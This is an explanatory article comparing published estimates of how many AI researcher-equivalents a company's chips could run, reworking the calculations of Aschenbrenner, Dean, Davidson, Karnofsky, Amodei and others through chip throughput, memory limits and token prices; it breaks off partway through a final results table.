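# How many AI researchers a stock of chips can run: the published estimates compared

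## The basic calculation and its terms

A given stock of specialised computer chips can run only so many copies of an AI model at once. If models can do the whole job of an AI researcher, that number will determine how much research labour a company can add without hiring anyone, so forecasts of fast AI progress tend to include an estimate of it. The published estimates differ widely. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, projected a few hundred thousand copies at the leading company in 2027. For the same year, *From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of *Situational Awareness* by former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, estimated 100 million researcher-equivalents.

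At face value, Aschenbrenner's figure is about 300 times Dean's. Some of the gap arises because the two authors counted different things, and some because they disagree about chips, models and people. Both calculations use the same four quantities, and most of the terms in this literature serve to define those quantities precisely.

### Counting chips

AI chips are processors that do many multiplications and additions in parallel. The five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million of them by late 2025, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI progress. Engineers state a chip's speed in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where one operation is a single multiplication or addition. Halving the bits used to represent each number roughly doubles the speed.

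Chips differ a good deal, so authors convert them to a common unit, usually the Nvidia H100 of 2022. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H100 SXM* lists its speed as 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, with 80 gigabytes of fast memory that the chip can read at 3.35 terabytes per second. One H100-equivalent, or H100e, is any amount of hardware with the same arithmetic speed as one H100. To convert a chip, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) divides its listed 8-bit speed by the H100's. The GB200, from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation, counts as about 2.5 H100e. Dean starts from total processing performance, which multiplies trillions of operations per second by bit length and comes to about 15,800 for an H100. Since 1,979 times 8 is 15,832, the two definitions agree. Some older estimates use A100-equivalents instead. The A100 preceded the H100 and has about a third of its arithmetic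 speed.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. OpenAI rents virtually all of this capacity from cloud companies. The number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the hardware it can use, whoever owns it.

### What a token costs

Developers use chips mainly for training, which adjusts a model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour), and for inference, which runs the finished model. Running an AI researcher is inference. The model reads and writes text in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. For each token, the chip performs one multiplication and one addition per parameter in use, which gives the rule that processing a token takes about 2 floating-point operations (FLOP) per active parameter.

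The calculation counts only active parameters because many large models use just a fraction of their parameters for each token. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) uses the open model Kimi K2.6 as its test case. Kimi K2.6 has a trillion parameters but activates 32 billion of them per token, so each token takes 64 billion operations. Attention, the step that relates each token to the text before it, adds more operations as the text gets longer.

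Dividing a chip's speed by the number of operations needed per token gives its maximum output. A model with 100 billion active parameters needs 200 billion operations per token, so an H100 could in principle produce about 10,000 tokens a second. Real systems produce far fewer. Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak arithmetic that does useful work, and Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* assumed it was between 5% and 30% for OpenAI's inference.

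Memory is the main reason utilisation is low. A chip can process a whole prompt in parallel, but it produces the answer one token at a time and has to read the parameters from memory again for each one. *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference* gives an extreme example in which 20 H100s run a model of 1.6 trillion parameters on one text at a time. The arithmetic for each token takes about 0.05 milliseconds but reading the parameters takes 27, so utilisation is about 0.2%.

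The remedy is batching: the chip fetches the parameters once and uses them for the next token of many different texts. For a model on a single chip, with short texts, Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, gives the time per token as the larger of two terms:

time per token = max( p × N ÷ B , 2 × N × b ÷ C )

N is the number of parameters, p the bytes each one occupies, B the memory bandwidth (the rate at which the chip reads its memory), C the chip's FLOP/s and b the number of texts in the batch. The left-hand term is reading time and the right-hand term is arithmetic time. Dividing the result by b gives chip-seconds per token. This falls as the batch grows, until the two terms are equal at b = p × C ÷ (2 × B). Beyond that point, a bigger batch slows every text down without reducing chip-seconds per token. For an H100 with one-byte parameters, the best batch is about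 295 texts, whatever the size of the model. If the model has 70 billion parameters, the chip then produces about 48 tokens a second for each text and about 14,000 in total, compared with a total of 48 for a batch of one.

A batch of 295 texts would not fit in the chip's memory, however. The parameters fill 70 of its 80 gigabytes, leaving 10 for the KV cache, the working memory a model keeps for each text it is processing. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026) puts the cache of one 128,000-token text at 42 gigabytes for Llama-3-70B, an open model of this size. That is about a third of a megabyte per token, so 10 gigabytes can hold about 30,000 tokens, or roughly 100 per text. An AI researcher working with a code base and a few papers needs far more. Operators get round the problem partly by spreading a model over many chips and pooling their memory, but long texts still shrink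 the batch, and the chips have to reread each text's cache for every new token.

In Epoch AI's May 2026 figures, which its analysts calibrated against real serving benchmarks, the same chip running the same model produces far fewer tokens a second when each request carries more text. With 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output per request, a rack of 72 GB200 chips running Kimi K2.6 produces about 400,000 output tokens a second, or about 5,600 per chip and 2,200 per H100e. With 128,000 tokens of input, the combined output of the world's Blackwell chips drops from 20 billion tokens a second to 500 million. If the same fortyfold fall applies to the single rack, an H100e produces about 55 tokens a second.

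For these reasons, the H100e, a measure of arithmetic, is an awkward unit for inference. Dean therefore estimates the number of AI researchers using H100 bandwidth-equivalents of 3.6 terabytes per second each. Nvidia's H200 counts as one H100e but 1.3 bandwidth-equivalents, because it has the same arithmetic speed but faster memory. The gap between the two measures can widen quickly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reported in November 2026 that capacity for running agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) had grown 4.6-fold in a year, against 2.6-fold for 8-bit arithmetic. A ratio of researchers to H100e calculated for older hardware will therefore tend to be too low for newer hardware.

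### The identity

The quantity that all of this detail goes into is throughput per chip: tokens generated per second by one H100e, summed over all the copies it serves. The rest is short:

researcher-equivalents = chips × research share × throughput per chip ÷ human token rate

The research share is the fraction of a company's chips that runs AI researchers, rather than training models, serving customers or running the experiments that the researchers design. Situational Awareness assigns half the chips to researchers and the other half to experiments. Dean assigns only 6% to researchers, reasoning that a larger share would produce more ideas than the remaining chips could test. This difference alone changes the estimated number of researchers by a factor of about eight.

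The human token rate is the number of tokens an author treats as equivalent to a given period of human thought or work. Aschenbrenner uses 100 tokens a minute, a rough guess based on the pace of internal monologue. Epoch AI assumes that people think at 380 words a minute, or about 500 tokens, which gives a fifth as many researchers as Aschenbrenner's rate on the same hardware.

Suppose a company has 1 million H100e and uses 10% of them to run AI researchers. Each chip produces 1,000 tokens a second, running a model with 100 billion active parameters at 10% utilisation, and a human researcher works at the equivalent of 10 tokens a second. The 100,000 research chips then produce 100 million tokens a second. Dividing by 10 gives 10 million researcher-equivalents, or 100 per research chip.

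The same numbers can be used to calculate how much hardware a given research staff would need. A thousand researchers at 10 tokens a second require 10,000 tokens a second, which is the output of ten chips, or slightly more than one standard eight-chip server. If research gets 10% of the company's chips, the company needs 100 chips in all. Throughput is the first assumption to check in this low estimate. With the fortyfold penalty for long texts, each chip produces 25 tokens a second, so the thousand researchers need 400 chips instead of ten, and the number of researchers the company can run falls from 10 million to 250,000.

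Because the formula only multiplies and divides, errors in its inputs compound. If three inputs are each off by a factor of five, and all three errors push the answer in the same direction, the answer is off by a factor of 125. An error of a factor of five would not be surprising in any of the last three inputs.

### Copies, speed and quality

"Number of researchers" can mean copies, copies multiplied by their speed, or copies adjusted for how good they are. A copy is one running instance of a model, however fast or slow. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* lists an October 2026 estimate of copies, which found that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million frontier-model agents at the same time. Memory is a natural basis for counting copies because each copy needs room for its cache.

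The identity uses only total tokens, so it gives a speed-adjusted count. The invented company's 10 million researcher-equivalents could be 10 million copies at human speed or 500,000 copies at 20 times human speed. Adjusting for speed explains part of the opening puzzle. Dean's figure for early 2027 is 300,000 copies at about 20 times human speed, or 6 million researcher-equivalents. This reduces the gap to Aschenbrenner's 100 million from about 300-fold to about 17-fold.

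Running fewer, faster copies reduces total output. Situational Awareness cites a rule from the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt that an operator can replace k³ parallel copies with one copy that runs k² times faster. With k = 5, one copy at 25 times the speed replaces 125 copies, and total output falls by four fifths. Splitting a model across more chips can make a copy faster by shortening the time each chip spends reading parameters. But the chips have to exchange results at every layer, and Erdil shows that past a certain number of chips this communication makes each token slower. In his simplified model, which ignores limits on network bandwidth, running at the highest possible speed takes about three times as many chip-seconds per token as running at the most efficient speed.

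Counting one copy that runs at 20 times human speed as 20 researchers is a convention, and probably a rough one. The fast copy can finish a long chain of dependent steps in a twentieth of the time, which 20 ordinary researchers cannot do by dividing up the work. But the 20 researchers can wait on 20 slow experiments at once.

Adjusting for quality is harder, and the correction can raise or lower the number of researchers. Epoch AI estimates that a person gets through about 30,000 tokens in an hour, while OpenAI's GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million on software tasks that take people an hour. The model therefore needs roughly 3 to 33 times as many tokens as a person on such tasks. In the identity, this correction raises the human token rate and cuts the number of researchers by the same factor. In the other direction, Dean projects that the number of copies will only double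 during 2027 while the model goes from superhuman coder to superintelligence. The number of copies and their speed don't reflect that improvement, and there is no agreed way to convert one superintelligent copy into a number of ordinary researchers.

### Working hours

The invented company's figure of 10 million counts researchers who work around the clock, as chips do. Its research chips produce 8.64 trillion tokens a day, while a person working eight hours at 10 tokens a second gets through 288,000. Dividing the first number by the second gives 30 million people working eight-hour days. This is three times the original figure because 24 divided by 8 is 3. With weekends off, the ratio would be 4.2 (168 hours in a week against 40).

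Measurements of agent use raise the same ambiguity. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that by June 2026, daily users of Codex, the company's coding agent, at the 99th percentile within OpenAI regularly generated more than 60 hours of agent work a day. Sixty hours is equivalent to two and a half copies running non-stop for a day, or seven and a half eight-hour human working days.

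The published estimates differ in the length of the working day they assume. Aschenbrenner's researchers run "day and night", while Epoch AI's digital worker processes 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. Aschenbrenner's 100 million researchers would equal 300 million eight-hour workers on the same chips.

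## An estimate from token prices: Situational Awareness

*Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, June 2024) uses token prices to reach an estimate of 100 million AI researchers. If a company's token sales just cover the cost of its chips, dividing the hourly price of a chip by the price of a token gives the number of tokens the chip produces in an hour. The calculation is in a footnote, and the table below reworks it without Aschenbrenner's rounding.

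| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per dollar, GPT-4 Turbo | 1,000 ÷ $0.03 | 33,333 |
| Tokens per A100-equivalent per hour | $1 × 33,333 | 33,333 |
| Chips needed for a trillion tokens an hour | 1 trillion ÷ 33,333 | 30 million |
| Human tokens per hour | 100 a minute × 60 | 6,000 |
| Researcher-equivalents on all the chips | 1 trillion ÷ 6,000 | 167 million |
| With half the chips kept back | 167 million ÷ 2 | 83 million |

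Aschenbrenner rounded 167 million up to 200 million and so ended with 100 million. He also argued that automated researchers would use the chips kept back for experiments at least ten times as effectively as people do.

The footnote gives the number of chips only as "10s of millions", but a trillion tokens an hour requires 30 million. Using 20 million chips instead would give 56 million researcher-equivalents, and using 90 million would give 250 million. The chip count is a forecast for 2027, when Aschenbrenner expected training clusters alone to exceed 10 million A100-equivalents and inference fleets to be much larger.

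Dividing the estimate by the number of chips removes that forecast. Each A100-equivalent that runs researchers supports 5.6 researcher-equivalents, or 6.7 with the rounded total of 200 million. The H100 has about 3.2 times the A100's arithmetic speed, so each H100e supports 17.6, or 21 with the rounded total. Counting the whole fleet, including the half kept back, halves these ratios.

The throughput used in these ratios is low. An A100-equivalent producing 33,333 tokens an hour produces about 9 a second, which corresponds to about 29 a second for an H100e. Epoch AI's figures for Kimi K2.6 imply 2,200 tokens a second per H100e with short texts and about 55 with very long ones. Aschenbrenner's total is still high because he assumed a very large fleet and a very low human token rate.

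That rate, 100 tokens a minute, is probably the weakest number in the calculation. At that rate, an AI researcher costs 18 cents an hour. Aschenbrenner expected models to use more tokens as they spent longer thinking, and wrote that the fixed rate already allowed for this, but that is true only if a model can do an hour of a researcher's work in 6,000 tokens. GPT-5 uses 100,000 to 1 million tokens on an hour-long software task, which is 17 to 167 times as many. Using those figures instead reduces his estimate from 100 million researchers to between 600,000 and 6 million.

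### From a price to a chip

The price of a token covers more than chips. If hardware accounts for a share s of the price, then

tokens per chip-hour = hourly cost of the chip ÷ (s × price per token)

Aschenbrenner in effect set s to 1. If OpenAI spent a quarter of its GPT-4 Turbo revenue on chips, each chip produced four times as many tokens as he inferred, and an H100e could run about 70 researcher-equivalents. If a company sells tokens for less than the hardware cost of producing them, s is above 1 and its chips produce fewer tokens than the price implies. The price therefore gives a minimum for throughput only if the seller's revenue covers its hardware costs.

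A higher hourly chip cost raises the estimate of how many tokens the chip produces. If an A100 had cost $2 an hour instead of $1, it would have needed to produce twice as many tokens at the same price to cover its cost. The hourly cost also includes the chipmaker's profit. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia earns relatively high margins, so some custom chips deliver more performance per dollar. If a developer uses such chips, the same token price implies fewer tokens per unit of hardware.

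The estimate in *Situational Awareness* leaves out the price of the text a model reads, which sellers also charge for. The $0.03 was GPT-4 Turbo's output price, and OpenAI charged a third as much for input. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, but only $0.20 per million for input that is already in the cache. If an agent reads 100,000 tokens of code and notes before it writes 1,000 tokens, the writing costs 4 cents. The reading costs 80 cents at the full input price, which brings the total to 21 times the cost of the writing. If all the input is cached, the reading costs 2 cents and the total is 1.5 times the cost of the writing.

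Even a single model's output price varies. OpenAI charges $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra and $10 for GPT-6 Sol. According to CloudZero, a vendor that writes about AI costs, customers pay half the standard Astra rate for batch jobs and double for a faster mode. AWS's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists $75 for requests with very long texts. The next table puts each of these prices into Aschenbrenner's formula, keeping his $1 per A100-equivalent-hour and 6,000 tokens per human hour.

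| Model and service | Output price per million tokens | Researcher-equivalents per H100e |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, 2024 | $30 | 17.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra, standard | $50 | 10.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra, batch | $25 | 21.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra, fast | $100 | 5.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra, long texts | $75 | 7.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $10 | 52.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $40 | 13.2 |

Astra's own list prices span a factor of four. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu 2026) points out that large customers also negotiate undisclosed discounts. If those discounts have grown, actual prices have fallen faster than list prices.

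### Why the newest model might cost the same per token

GPT-4 Turbo could not do an AI researcher's job. Aschenbrenner was pricing a far more capable model in 2027, which he assumed would cost about as much per token as GPT-4 Turbo. He supported this assumption by noting that GPT-4 cost less in 2024 than GPT-3 had at its release.

He also argued from the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how best to divide training compute between a larger model and more training text. Under these laws, the best model size grows with the square root of training compute. Aschenbrenner expected effective compute, meaning physical compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms, to grow about 100,000-fold in the four years to the end of 2027. Model size, and with it the cost per token, would then grow by the square root of that, or about 316-fold. But about half of the growth in orders of magnitude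 would come from better algorithms, which is also a factor of about 316. If they made models cheaper to run by as much as they made them cheaper to train, the cost per token would stay about the same.

That condition is hard to meet. Suppose better algorithms let a developer reach the same performance with 316 times less training compute. By the same square-root law, the model shrinks only about 18-fold, and the cost per token still rises 18-fold over the four years, roughly doubling each year. Savings specific to inference would have to offset that rise. Aschenbrenner conceded that training gains don't always carry over to inference, but pointed out that many inference-specific savings exist. One is activating only some of a model's parameters for each token, as Kimi K2.6 does.

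List prices have stayed close to flat so far. Output from the most capable public models costs $40 to $50 per million tokens in December 2026, compared with $30 for GPT-4 Turbo in 2024. Prices moved unevenly in between. For example, Anthropic launched Fable 5 at $50, less than half the price of its earlier Claude Mythos Preview. Zhu found that the average posted price of benchmarked models across the wider market rose by about 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. New models were usually priced close to the models they surpassed.

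### The falling price of a fixed capability

This appears to conflict with Epoch AI's price measurements. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises an Epoch AI study of the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. That price fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a version of OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of doctoral-level science questions, for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for $0.0004 a question.

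Epoch AI's measurement doesn't contradict Aschenbrenner's assumption, which concerns the newest model. A customer who always buys the newest model pays roughly the same per token each year and gets a better model, while one who needs only the performance of last year's best model can switch to a much cheaper one.

The number of researchers a chip can run depends on how long models have been able to do the job. Suppose a model first matches a human researcher in January 2027 and costs $30 per million output tokens. Aschenbrenner's ratio of 17.6 researchers per H100e applies at that point. If the price of the same capability then falls 13-fold over the next year, entirely from getting more out of each chip, the ratio rises to 229.

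Better algorithms probably don't explain the whole fall in token prices. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) measured a fall of 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025 and tried to separate its causes. They looked at open-weight models, whose prices should stay close to cost because any company can run them and compete, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. They attributed the remaining fall, about 3-fold a year, to better algorithms. Cheaper hardware lets a company buy more chips, and thinner margins lower a customer's bill, but neither lets an H100e run more researchers. With a 3-fold gain a year, the ratio in January 2028 is 53.

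The timing of the price falls also suggests that shrinking margins explain some of them. Roodman and Bye report that the price of a given performance level falls 75-fold a year when a model first reaches it, slowing to 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies may charge a premium until competitors catch up. If so, the first price of an AI researcher would contain an unusually large margin, and Aschenbrenner's method would underestimate how many the chips could run.

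The estimated rate of decline also depends on how prices are measured. Zhu's quality-adjusted index of price per token fell by only about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from roughly 10% to 59%. It covers models across the whole range of quality, whereas Epoch AI tracks the cheapest model that reaches a given score. Epoch AI's measure better fits a company staffing a research department, which could choose the cheapest adequate model. But benchmark questions are short and easy to mark, and the cost of months of open-ended research may not fall at the same rate.

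The price per task can also rise while the price per token stays flat. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models on benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models were larger and reasoned at greater length. Developers can also reduce the number of tokens a task takes, as OpenAI did in training Astra. Aschenbrenner assumes a constant human token rate, which accounts for neither change.

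### Trading copies for speed

Aschenbrenner expected automated researchers to work much faster than people. To estimate how many copies he would have to give up for that speed, he used Steinhardt's rule that one copy running k² times faster replaces k³ copies.

Steinhardt derived the rule in *How fast can we perform a forward pass*. Most of a model's work is multiplying by large grids of parameters, and an operator can cut each grid into square blocks and give every block to a different chip. Steinhardt makes the blocks k times narrower, which spreads the model over k² times as many chips, and makes the batch k times smaller. Each chip then does k³ times less arithmetic per step but moves only k² times less data. Data movement therefore limits the speed, so each step runs k² times faster and the chip's utilisation falls to 1/k of what it was.

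With k = 5, the model uses 25 times as many chips and serves a fifth as many texts at once, so each fast copy replaces 125 ordinary ones.

Aschenbrenner applied k = 5 to copies that already ran at 5 times human speed, and got about 1 million copies at about 100 times human speed. He counted the original speed twice. Ending with 1 million copies requires starting with 125 million, so he must have treated his 100 million researchers as 100 million copies, each running at 5 times human speed. But he had calculated the 100 million from total tokens, at 100 tokens a minute each. A copy at 5 times human speed produces 500 tokens a minute, so the same chips can run only 20 million such copies.

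Starting from 20 million copies, k = 5 gives 160,000 copies at 125 times human speed, or 20 million researcher-equivalents. Starting from 100 million gives 800,000 copies at that speed, five times too many. The error affects only the faster workforce that he derived from the original 100 million.

The starting speed of 5 times human also depends on the token rate assumed for human thought. Steinhardt (2023), in *What will GPT-2030 look like*, reported that GPT-4 produced 370 words a minute in April 2023, or about 490 tokens. This is about five times the 100 tokens a minute that Aschenbrenner assumed for humans. Steinhardt put human thought at 380 words a minute, and by that measure GPT-4 ran at about human speed.

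The rule also ignores latency, the fixed delay in fetching and sending data, which Steinhardt put at about 1.5 microseconds per multiplication on a cluster of A100s. The multiplication itself takes about 1.2 microseconds at the fastest fully efficient setting, so a system already running there would gain less than a factor of two from k = 5. GPT-4 was much slower than that setting allows, at about 120 milliseconds per token. Steinhardt estimated that 0.7 milliseconds was possible for a model with 160 multiplications in sequence. A 25-fold speed-up over GPT-4 was therefore plausible, but its cost is uncertain because the rule assumes the system starts at the fastest efficient setting.

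Commercial prices offer a rough check. MindStudio's *GPT-6 Astra Pricing, API Cost, and Rollout* describes Astra's fast mode as about 2.5 times faster for roughly double the price. Under Steinhardt's rule, a 2.5-fold speed-up means k = 1.6, so the hardware cost per token should rise only 1.6-fold. Profit may explain some of the gap between that increase and the doubled price. Shan, Nishball and Quilici (2026), in the chip-industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, suggest that fast modes could earn higher gross margins than ordinary service.

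Aschenbrenner based his largest figure, 100 million researchers each working at 100 times human speed, on expected improvements in algorithms rather than on Steinhardt's rule. He expected automated researchers to discover algorithms that made models 10 or 100 times faster, and he cited Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which was about 10 times faster than the original GPT-4 and reasoned about as well. A workforce of that size and speed equals 10 billion researcher-equivalents, so the same chips would have to produce 100 times as many tokens. A faster model doesn't guarantee this, because an operator can also shorten response times by spreading a model over more chips, which by Steinhardt's rule reduces the total number of tokens.

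## Estimates from reusing the training cluster

Other estimates are based on the chips that trained the model rather than on token prices. Companies train large models on clusters of thousands of linked chips. Once a training run ends, the company can use the same cluster to run copies of the model. *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, by the pseudonymous writer devrandom, calls this a compute overhang, meaning that the hardware to run many powerful AI systems exists before the software does. On this reasoning, the size of a training run gives a rough minimum for the number of copies its owner could run on the day the model is ready.

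### 300,000 copies of GPT-4

Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, estimated how many copies of GPT-4 its training cluster could run, on the blog Planned Obsolescence and in a podcast interview, Future of Life Institute's *Tom Davidson on How Quickly AI Could Automate the Economy* (2023). He took GPT-4's training run to be 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP over 115 days, or about 3 × 10¹⁸ useful operations a second. Under the Chinchilla scaling laws, the best training run uses about 20 tokens of text per parameter, which implies a model with 500 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens. Each token the model generates then takes a trillion operations, so the cluster can generate 3 million tokens a second. Davidson allowed each copy 10 tokens a second, which he considered generous for everything a person writes, says and thinks. At that rate, the cluster could run 300,000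 copies.

*Counting AGIs* (Stewart Hunter and Taylor, 2024), a post that reviews several of these estimates and adds its own, misprints this calculation in two places. It starts the division from 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would give 2 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. It also gives training compute as 2 × parameters × tokens, instead of the usual 6 × parameters × tokens, which is needed to get Davidson's 500 billion parameters. Neither error matters much. Epoch AI later estimated GPT-4's training compute at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but starting from that figure makes both the model and the cluster smaller, and the answer is still about 250,000 copies.

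Converting Davidson's figure to chips requires an assumption about how much of a chip's speed training uses. An H100 can do about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, half its 8-bit speed. If training uses 40% of that, each chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second, and GPT-4's cluster was equivalent to about 7,500 H100s. Each H100e could therefore run 40 copies, which together would generate 400 tokens a second, while Aschenbrenner's prices imply only 29. Davidson's number of copies per H100e is only just over twice Aschenbrenner's 17.6, because Davidson assumed that a person gets through six times as many tokens.

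Davidson probably overestimated both the chips' utilisation and the size of the model. His method assumes that chips work as efficiently when running a model as when training it. At the 5% to 30% utilisation that Epoch AI assumed for OpenAI's inference, an H100e could run only 5 to 30 copies. But GPT-4 is believed to have 1.76 trillion parameters and to activate perhaps a tenth of them for each token. If so, each token takes about a third as many operations as Davidson thought. The two errors roughly cancel. Stewart Hunter and Taylor cite an estimate by the writer Benjamin Todd that GPT-4 produces about 256 tokens a second on an H100, allowing for limited memory bandwidth. At the rate Davidson assumed for a human, that is 26 copies per chip.

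### Why the number of copies grows

Davidson expected the number of copies to rise tenfold with each generation of models. He assumed that the next model would have 10 times as many parameters and 10 times as much training text, and that the one after it would grow by the same factors. Training compute grows with the product of the two, so it rises 100-fold per generation, while the compute needed to generate a token rises only tenfold. The table shows the results, assuming each training run lasts 115 days. Its GPT-5 and GPT-6 are models Davidson hypothesized in 2023, and OpenAI's later models of those names may not resemble them.

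| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Cluster (H100e) | Copies | Copies per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 500 billion | 10 trillion | 7,500 | 300,000 | 40 |
| GPT-5 | 5 trillion | 100 trillion | 750,000 | 3 million | 4 |
| GPT-6 | 50 trillion | 1 quadrillion | 75 million | 30 million | 0.4 |

The total number of copies rises even though each chip runs fewer of them, because the cluster grows faster than the model. Applying the GPT-4 ratio of 40 copies per H100e to the GPT-6 cluster would give 3 billion copies, a hundred times Davidson's figure.

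A little algebra shows what drives the total. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter for each token of text, and generating a token takes 2, so a cluster can generate about three times as many tokens in a day as it can train on. If utilisation is the same for both,

copies = 3 × training tokens ÷ (training time × tokens per second per copy)

The number of parameters cancels out of the formula. With 10 trillion training tokens and 115 days, it gives Davidson's figure of 300,000. If the amount of training text and the length of training runs stayed fixed, larger clusters would not run more copies. A developer who used all the extra compute to add parameters would get a better model but could only run the same number of copies.

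The length of the training run matters just as much, as devrandom's example shows. Meta trained Llama 3 70B on a cluster of about 24,000 chips. Devrandom estimated that an H100 produces 2,000 tokens a second for a model of this size and gave each copy 40 tokens a second, so each chip runs 50 copies and the cluster runs about 1.2 million. At Davidson's rate of 10 tokens a second, each copy counts as four researcher-equivalents, which makes 200 per chip.

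However, the cluster was very large for the model. Llama 3 was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, and at 40% utilisation 24,000 H100s could have trained the 70-billion-parameter version in about eight days. Training it in 100 days would take about 1,800 chips, which could run only 90,000 copies. Meta was also training a 400-billion-parameter model at the time. If throughput falls in proportion to model size, the full cluster could run about 210,000 copies of that model.

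Devrandom assumed that the ratios for Llama 3 would hold for a model with human-level abilities, partly because a child takes in a broadly similar amount of data. But devrandom also estimated that a person takes in about 6 × 10¹⁵ bits in their first 20 years, which is about 30 times the 2 × 10¹⁴ bits for Llama 3. If a human-level model needed 30 times as much text, and its developer bought enough chips to train it in the same time, the formula would give 30 times as many copies.

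### Karnofsky's copy-years and the human brain

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky estimated that the developer of the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each. He drew on Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates how much computation it would take to train and run advanced AI, partly by comparison with the brain. He assumed that training would take 10³⁰ FLOP and that running one copy would take 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 10¹⁶ seconds of running time, enough to run about 317 million copies for a year each.

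That result is a quantity of labour, and converting it to a headcount requires the length of the training run. A cluster that took a year to train the model could run 317 million copies at once, while one that took 100 days must have been larger and could run about 1.2 billion. In both cases, an H100e doing 400 trillion useful operations a second can support four copies at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s each, so the one-year cluster would need about 79 million H100e.

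Karnofsky chose the inputs to describe a world in which human-level AI arrives early, around 2036. His 10¹⁴ FLOP/s is about a tenth of the biological anchors report's central estimate of the compute needed to run such an AI. Using the central estimate with the same training run would reduce his total to about 32 million copy-years. He noted that using all the report's central assumptions would instead raise his total, because they also include a much larger training run.

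The best-known figure for the brain comes from Joe Carlsmith's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software, which he warned might be very hard to create. At that rate, an H100e supports 0.4 of a researcher. Davidson's figures for GPT-6 give the same ratio, since 10 tokens a second at 100 trillion operations each is also 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Davidson's figures for GPT-4 imply a hundredth as much compute.

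The brain figure doesn't depend on any particular language model, so researchers who expect AI to move beyond language models may prefer it. But it can't show how efficiently the first adequate software will use a chip, because a model could need more or less arithmetic than a brain for the same work. Even among people who accept the approach, the figure is uncertain by about a factor of ten. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who has written about the brain's computing power, prefers 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, while another researcher who spent months on the question settled slightly above 10¹⁵.

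### Amodei's "country of geniuses"

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the resources used to train a powerful model could be reused to run millions of copies of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He said this number of copies matched the cluster sizes projected for about 2027, and he summed up the result as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". A million copies at 10 times human speed would equal 10 million researchers, and several million at 100 times would equal hundreds of millions.

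Amodei gave no chip count, but the projections that Stewart Hunter and Taylor took from Epoch AI allow a rough conversion. In those projections, the largest possible training run of 2027 uses about 3.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which would occupy 1.1 million H100e for 100 days. On a cluster of that size, each million copies works out to 9 to 90 researcher-equivalents per H100e.

The speed multiplier is the less certain part of Amodei's estimate. He based it on models that could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps 20, and he expected faster chips to keep offsetting the slowdown from larger models. For a 500-word page, that is about 60 times the average human reading speed and 30 times the average typing speed. But a model doing research generates tokens mostly to think, and 500 words in 20 seconds is only about four times the 380 words a minute that Epoch AI assumes for human thought.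 By that comparison, a million copies would equal about 4 million researchers rather than 10 to 100 million.

### The five methods of *Counting AGIs*

Stewart Hunter and Taylor estimated how many human professionals' worth of AI could run when artificial general intelligence (AI that can do virtually anything a human professional can) first arrives. They took Epoch AI's projections of the largest feasible training run in each year, assumed that every run lasts 100 days, and divided the resulting computing speed by the speed needed to run one AI worker. They repeated this for several estimates of the speed needed per worker and four human token rates, from 1.16 tokens a second (average typing speed) to 13.33. The highest rate comes from Davidson, who said "10 words per second" in the interview, although his written calculation used 10 tokens per second.

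The next table gives their results for 2030 at the rate of 13.33 tokens a second. They expected a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP that year. The last column again assumes 40% utilisation in training, which makes the 2030 cluster about 55 million H100e. The chip method uses a separate forecast of 102 million H100e.

| Method | Cost of one AI worker | Population in 2030 | Per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
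| 1, from GPT-3 | Grows in proportion to training compute | 7,800 | 0.0001 |
| 1, from GPT-4 | Grows in proportion to training compute | 52,000 | 0.0009 |
| 2, flat costs | Stays at GPT-4's level | 6.1 billion | 110 |
| 3, human brain | Fixed at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 22 million | 0.4 |
| 4, chips | Grows with the square root of training compute | 19.6 million | 0.2 |
| 4, with better use of memory | Grows with the square root of training compute | 65 million | 0.6 |

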